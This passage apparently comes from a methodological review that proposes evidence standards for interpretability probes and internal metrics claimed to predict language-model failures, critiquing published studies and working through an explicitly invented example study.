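The best intervention corrected 24% of the missed hazards. This may overstate its effect, because the researchers built the direction from the same cases they tried to correct. They report its effect only on hazards, so it might also have increased false alarms on harmless messages. Fixing the features changed nothing, but neither did fixing random ones. Without a positive control, we can't tell whether these features have no influence or the intervention was too weak to affect any output.

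Basu and colleagues describe a gap of 53 percentage points between Qwen's knowledge and its behavior. They calculate it by subtracting the model's detection rate of 45% from the probe's AUROC of 98.2%, but these are different kinds of quantity. The detection rate also depends on the keywords used to grade the answers, and it rose to 73% with a refined list.

A more basic problem is that the AUROC may partly reflect where the messages came from. Physicians wrote half of the messages for the study, and the other half came from real patients. The physicians' half contains 132 of the 144 hazards, and the patients' half contains 188 of the 256 harmless messages. We calculate that a score based only on a message's source would have an AUROC of 0.83. This resembles the batch effect in the ovarian cancer data. The probe also had an AUROC of 0.964 at the first layer recorded, where activations still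 depend heavily on the individual words. A classifier that used only the text might therefore do almost as well, but Basu and colleagues did not report one.

The probe also predicts whether a message is hazardous, which is different from predicting whether the model will make a mistake. The relevant figure for predicting mistakes is the AUROC for separating missed hazards from recognised ones. It was 0.814, but the researchers appear to have calculated it on the same cases they used to build the direction.

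The study is still good evidence that accurate prediction does not guarantee control, but it does not fully test Prentice's condition, which would require measuring the probe's score again after each intervention. Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe as a separate monitor that sends risky cases to a person. The failed interventions don't count against this use, because a monitor only has to predict. But the monitor would need testing on new messages from a single source.

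### Where models differ from patients

Some evidence is easier to get about models than about patients. A developer can copy a model, restore its exact state and run it with and without an intervention thousands of times, whereas a doctor can't give the same patient both a drug and a placebo under identical conditions. Marek and colleagues note that within-person and interventional studies often need far fewer participants than studies of differences between people. Interpretability researchers can routinely use both designs and can measure reliability by repeating the measurement, so they have less justification than medical researchers for relying on a pooled correlation.

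Other evidence is harder to get in model research. Medical researchers can recruit thousands of people, but there are only a few independent frontier models. A biomarker is also the same molecule in every patient, while a direction in one model's activations usually has no exact counterpart in another's. Researchers can lock a probe and test it on new prompts or in another laboratory. For a new model, they generally have to rebuild the probe, but they can reuse the procedure for building it.

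The largest studies in Ioannidis and Panagiotou's sample appeared a median of five years after the famous ones. A developer may replace a model several times in that period, so a correction that slow would come after people had stopped using the metric. Researchers therefore have to validate an internal metric externally while the model is still in use, or test whether the same procedure for building the metric works on each successor.

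## A standard of evidence for internal predictors of failure

Interpretability researchers have no agreed way to judge a claim that an internal metric predicts failure. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of open problems, notes that researchers do not even agree on how to assess whether an interpretation is complete or generalisable. Medical researchers separated their evidence by stage of development, but for internal metrics, separating evidence by the claim it supports is more useful, because a metric that identifies hard prompts may be useless for stopping a bad run.

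We put together the five claims below and the minimum evidence for each. Many of the requirements come from published proposals, which we name as they come up.

### Five claims and their minimum evidence

| Claim | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| The metric ranks prompts by difficulty | An association with failure rates within each model, on prompts that played no part in building the metric, reported next to a question-only baseline |
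| The metric flags a failing run | A within-task AUROC whose interval lies above 0.5, measured at a point that a live monitor could recognise |
| The metric adds to output-based information | A gain over a predictor that has everything the user already has, tested on the same runs, with an interval for the gain |
| The metric ranks models | A correlation over independent models that does not depend on any one of them, confirmed on new models with the same procedure |
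| The metric identifies something developers can change to reduce failures | An experiment in which changing it lowers the failure rate on new prompts by more than a random change of the same size, without spoiling successful runs |

A metric can meet one of these minimums without meeting those above it. Meeting one shows only that a relationship exists, and that relationship may be too weak to use. A monitor with a within-task AUROC of 0.55 could meet the minimum in the second row and still waste computation. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues therefore recommend comparing any policy for stopping runs with one that uses the same computation on more promising tasks. In their replays, the within-task AUROC needed for stopping runs to help rose from about 0.84–0.93 to 0.90–1.00 when the monitor made more of its mistakes on harder tasks.

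Whether a metric satisfies the third row depends on what other information the user has. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, adding a probe's score to a text baseline raised the detection AUROC by 0.034 to 0.041, with intervals that exclude zero. This is good evidence of incremental value for a user who has the same text features. A user who also has other information, such as other models' results on the same problems, would need a stronger baseline.

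In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims by the kind of causal evidence they need. An association means that a component's activity correlates with an outcome. An intervention shows that changing the component changes the outcome, usually on average over many prompts. A counterfactual concerns what would have happened on one particular prompt if the component had been different. The researchers used language models to classify 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that the wording of about half could imply stronger evidence than the method provided. That share is uncertain, because seven models given identical instructions put it anywhere from 34% to 66%.

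On this scale, our first four claims are all associations. The scale therefore can't be used to detect a common mistake, which is to report that a probe "predicts failure" when this is true only because the probe distinguishes hard tasks from easy ones. Our standard divides associations more finely to detect this mistake.

For the fifth claim, Lin and Liu (2026) propose a useful rule in another paper with the short title *Position*. None of the 10 interpretability papers they examined had a section setting out the assumptions behind its causal claims. They want researchers to state whether a claim is causal, how the study isolates the cause and what it assumes. They also want researchers to test at least one assumption and explain how the conclusion would change if the assumptions were false. In an experiment that pushes activations along a "risk" direction, for example, one assumption is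 that the push changes only risk. Researchers could test this by checking whether the push also shortens answers or increases refusals.

### What a paper should report

The table lists what to report under this standard. The within-task item follows the recommendations of Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, and Bulut argues that any paper reporting a high pooled AUROC needs either a question-only baseline or a within-problem result. The null model comes from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. Frozen thresholds and external validation are established practice in biomarker research. We chose the other items and the details.

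| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | Whether a data point is a run, prompt, experimental condition or model, and the effective sample size |
| Reliability | How closely scores agree when researchers rebuild the metric with other texts or seeds, and how many attempts each failure rate is based on |
| Question-only baseline | Its score on the same data, with the model's identity included if several models are pooled |
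| Within-task result | The AUROC and its interval, the number of units with both outcomes, the share of pairs from the same unit, and the gap from the pooled AUROC |
| Grouped and locked splits | What stays together in each split, such as a problem or software repository, and how often anyone has scored the locked set |
| Null model | Its score after the same procedure, including any search for the best layer |
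| Number of independent models | Which models share a base or developer, and the range of correlations when researchers leave out each model in turn |
| Excluded data | How many runs each condition lost and why, and the result under other ways of counting them |
| Frozen threshold | The value, when researchers fixed it, and the false alarms and missed failures it produced |
| External validation | Whether the prompts, models or laboratory were new, and what the researchers had to rebuild |

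Some items will not apply to every paper. A paper about sending hard questions to a stronger model doesn't need a within-task result, but it should state that it has none so that readers don't assume the metric works as a monitor.

A report of a weak within-task result should also give the smallest true AUROC that the study had an 80% chance of detecting, and the result of a positive control. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues calculate the first as 0.5 + 2.80σ, where σ is the standard error of the within-task AUROC. For their positive control, they gave their probe a feature that encoded the outcome, and it scored 1.000. It scored near chance with random noise or shuffled labels.

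### An invented study

Suppose researchers use the same procedure to train a probe for each of six open-weight models, using activations over the first 500 tokens of the model's answer. They test the probes on 200 new prompts, with ten attempts per prompt from each model, which gives 12,000 runs and 1,200 prompt-model units. The pooled AUROC is 0.85, compared with 0.83 for a baseline that uses only the prompt's text. The within-task AUROC is 0.54, with a 95% interval from 0.50 to 0.58. Across the six models, the average probe score correlates with the failure rate at 0.9. The researchers conclude that the probe detects failures as they develop and can identify unsafe models.

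The claim that the probe ranks prompts by difficulty probably stands. If every unit had the same balance of successes and failures, only one pair in 1,200 would come from the same unit, so the pooled AUROC describes differences between prompts and between models. The researchers could separate the two by calculating the AUROC for each model, which requires no new data. An AUROC of 0.85 is not very impressive, because failure rates alone can produce a similar one. On τ²-bench, a set of customer-service and similar tasks for AI agents, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues scored each run by the failure rate of the same model's other attempts at the task and found a median AUROC of 0.855 over 18 combinations of subject area, model and settings.

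The probe's lead of 0.02 over the baseline could come entirely from recognising which model is answering, since the baseline sees only the prompt. On LiveClawBench, adding the model's identity to a predictor that used a task's difficulty label and subject raised its pooled AUROC by a similar amount, from 0.826 to 0.845. The researchers should therefore add the model's identity to their baseline.

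The researchers compared the probe with the baseline but never combined the two. The combined AUROC might be no higher than 0.85. It would be about 0.92 if the two scores were independent within the failures and within the successes, and normally distributed with equal variances. Even a clear gain over the question alone would not establish the third claim, because by the 500th token a user also has the beginning of the answer and perhaps the token probabilities. The study has no baseline that includes these, but the researchers could build one from their existing runs if they saved the text and probabilities.

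The probe does not detect developing failures well enough to justify stopping runs. Even the top of the interval, 0.58, is far below the level at which stopping runs helped in the replays. Those replays used long programming tasks, so the exact threshold may not carry over, but stopping runs based on a probe that scores this close to chance would discard many good answers in any setting.

It is still unclear whether the probe contains any information about individual runs. The standard error is about 0.02, so the study had an 80% chance of detecting a true AUROC of about 0.557 or more, but only about an even chance of detecting 0.54. With about twice as many similar prompts, the chance of detecting 0.54 would rise to 80%. Before collecting them, the researchers should check whether a later reading is more informative, because signals about individual runs tend to grow as a run proceeds. They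 would then need to test the reading they chose on new prompts.

The study's correlation of 0.9 does not establish that the probe can rank models by failure rate. With six independent models, Fisher's 95% interval runs from 0.33 to 0.99. If the six were three pairs of close relatives, the effective sample size could be close to three, for which the formula gives no finite interval. A better test would be to freeze the procedure, apply it to new models from other developers, and record the predicted order before measuring any failure rates. With four new models, an uninformative metric would have a 1 in 24 chance of getting the whole order right. The study also provides no evidence that changing what the probe measures would reduce failures, because the researchers did not test such a change.

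The researchers could fairly say that the probe identifies prompts on which these models are likely to fail about as well as a baseline that uses the prompt's text. There is little reason to use the probe for routing, because the baseline is nearly as accurate and gives its prediction before the model has written anything, while the probe can't give one until the model has written 500 tokens.

### Two published proposals

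*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes three criteria for using interpretability to evaluate models. A claim is falsifiable if a targeted test could prove it wrong. It is reproducible if the method finds the same mechanism in repeated runs and under small changes to the data. It is predictive if it specifies in advance how the model will behave in new conditions, including possible failures that nobody has yet observed.

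They illustrate the criteria with a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish and has to choose a gender. Suppose every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that leads the model to choose the masculine form could then represent "doctor" or "male", since both explanations fit the data perfectly. Only the first would mean the model infers gender from profession. Sentences about women who are doctors, or men who are not, would distinguish the two explanations. A metric tested only on new prompts of the same kind has the same weakness.

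Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against the criteria, and none meets all three.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models (built around concepts that experts label) | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

These ratings are judgements made without a scoring procedure. The "yes" for probes seems too generous as a general rating. Said and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy may be reproducible when its direction is not, so the rating depends on which of the two a paper makes claims about. The criteria also contain no numerical thresholds. They could rule out an explanation that no experiment could contradict, but the researchers in our invented study could not use them to conclude that 0.54 is too low.

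*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 competition in which participants predict whether a model's correct answer to an olympiad-level mathematics problem is robust. Each submission receives a problem, a model that solved it and a type of change, such as renamed variables, added distractions or typing errors. It must predict whether the model will fail on most of the changed versions. Mathematicians wrote a symbolic solution for each problem, so the organisers can generate new versions and calculate the correct answers. In early trials, renaming reduced one model's accuracy on a problem from 60% to 20%, and rephrasing another problem reduced GPT-5.2's accuracy on it from 100% to 60%.

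The rules satisfy several items on our list. The test set has 30 unpublished problems, which participants never see. Submissions run on the organisers' computers without internet access, and each team gets a limited number. The organisers planned to include at least eight models, for about 240 test cases.

The main weakness is that the test uses new problems but no new types of model, since the public validation data cover every type in the test set. A method could score well by learning which models are generally fragile. The Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* website describes a slightly different contest, in which methods try to pick the robust model from a pair. Comparing two models on the same problem removes the effect of the problem's difficulty, but not the advantage of knowing which model is usually more robust. A baseline that uses only the model's identity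 would measure that advantage. The rules also allow methods to use token probabilities and other outputs, so a winning entry would not by itself show that activations add anything.

No final results had appeared by early December 2026, and the organisers plan a workshop on December 11. They have published results for two baselines, tested with one 8-billion-parameter model on a small sample. Guessing would be 50% accurate. A probe at the last token of the problem was 58% accurate, with a margin of error of 7.5 percentage points, and a classifier based on the model's confidence during its reasoning was 69% accurate, with a margin of error of 10 points. With margins this wide, it is not clear that the classifier is better.

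The final scores will also be less precise than they would be with 240 independent cases, because the cases come from only 30 problems. If a method scored 69% and every case were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 63% to 75%. If all the cases from a problem had the same outcome, it would run from about 52% to 86%. Štefánik and colleagues plan to bootstrap over test examples, but resampling whole problems would be safer.

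### Objections to the standard

Ten attempts per prompt take about ten times as much compute as one, but researchers can often avoid this by using runs that others have published. Bulut analyzed public data without generating any new answers. The data included 16,384 attempts by a 70-billion-parameter model at 64 graduate-level science questions, where the pass rate of a question's other attempts predicted an attempt's success with an AUROC of 0.917. Mahale also points out that measuring how far a circuit depends on analysis choices takes little compute compared with the search that finds the circuit.

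The objection does hold for rare failures. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts at a prompt, a developer needs about 6,900 attempts for an even chance of seeing one, so a within-task test would be impractical for most developers. They could test the metric on failures they provoke deliberately, but should say that they haven't tested it on failures that occur naturally. The cost of training or finding many independent large models is also hard to avoid, and a developer who has only six should not claim to have a general method for ranking models.

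Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that interpretability has enough experience to begin setting minimal guidelines, though they accept that a new field benefits from informal exploration. They cite two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same behaviour in neural networks. A third study found that both were partly right, but that differences in method had made them impossible to compare.

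The standard should apply once a paper claims that a metric predicts failure, or a developer starts to rely on it. Exploratory work should be exempt. Someone who searches 10,000 features for a promising one can publish it as a candidate without external validation, as long as the paper gives the number searched. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and they want guidelines to stay open to revision. Both points apply to our list, particularly since the REMARK checklist seems to have changed reporting so little.

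Another objection, that causal experiments make correlations unnecessary, is largely right for the fifth claim. A controlled experiment that reduces failures is better evidence for a developer with that goal than any correlation, and the metric need not have predicted failures beforehand. But such an experiment does not show which runs will fail. Suppose that pushing activations ten standard deviations along a direction raises the failure rate from 10% to 50%. In ordinary runs, activations might stay within three standard deviations of the average, and their position along the direction might be unrelated to failures, in which case a monitor based on that position would be useless.

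Causal experiments have limits too. Joshi and colleagues note that altering a behaviour by changing one component does not show that the component is necessary for it. An intervention that makes a model refuse harmful requests in one set of tests may still fail against new jailbreaks.

The last objection is that a useful predictor needs no explanation. We mostly agree, and none of the first four claims requires researchers to know why a metric works. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also treats explanations pragmatically, as models useful for prediction and control. Joshi and colleagues discuss a stronger version, which they attribute to Nanda and colleagues, that progress is measured by success on well-chosen practical tasks. They reply that success on one task is informative about another only if the method has found something that matters in both, and cite probes that stopped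 working when the data changed.

Knowing why a probe works can help a developer anticipate where it will fail. If it works by recognising unfamiliar names, for example, it will probably miss errors about famous people. A developer who doesn't know why the probe works can still use it, but has to keep checking a random sample of recent runs, including ones the probe rated as safe. If the failure rate at a given score changes, the developer has to recalibrate or withdraw the probe.
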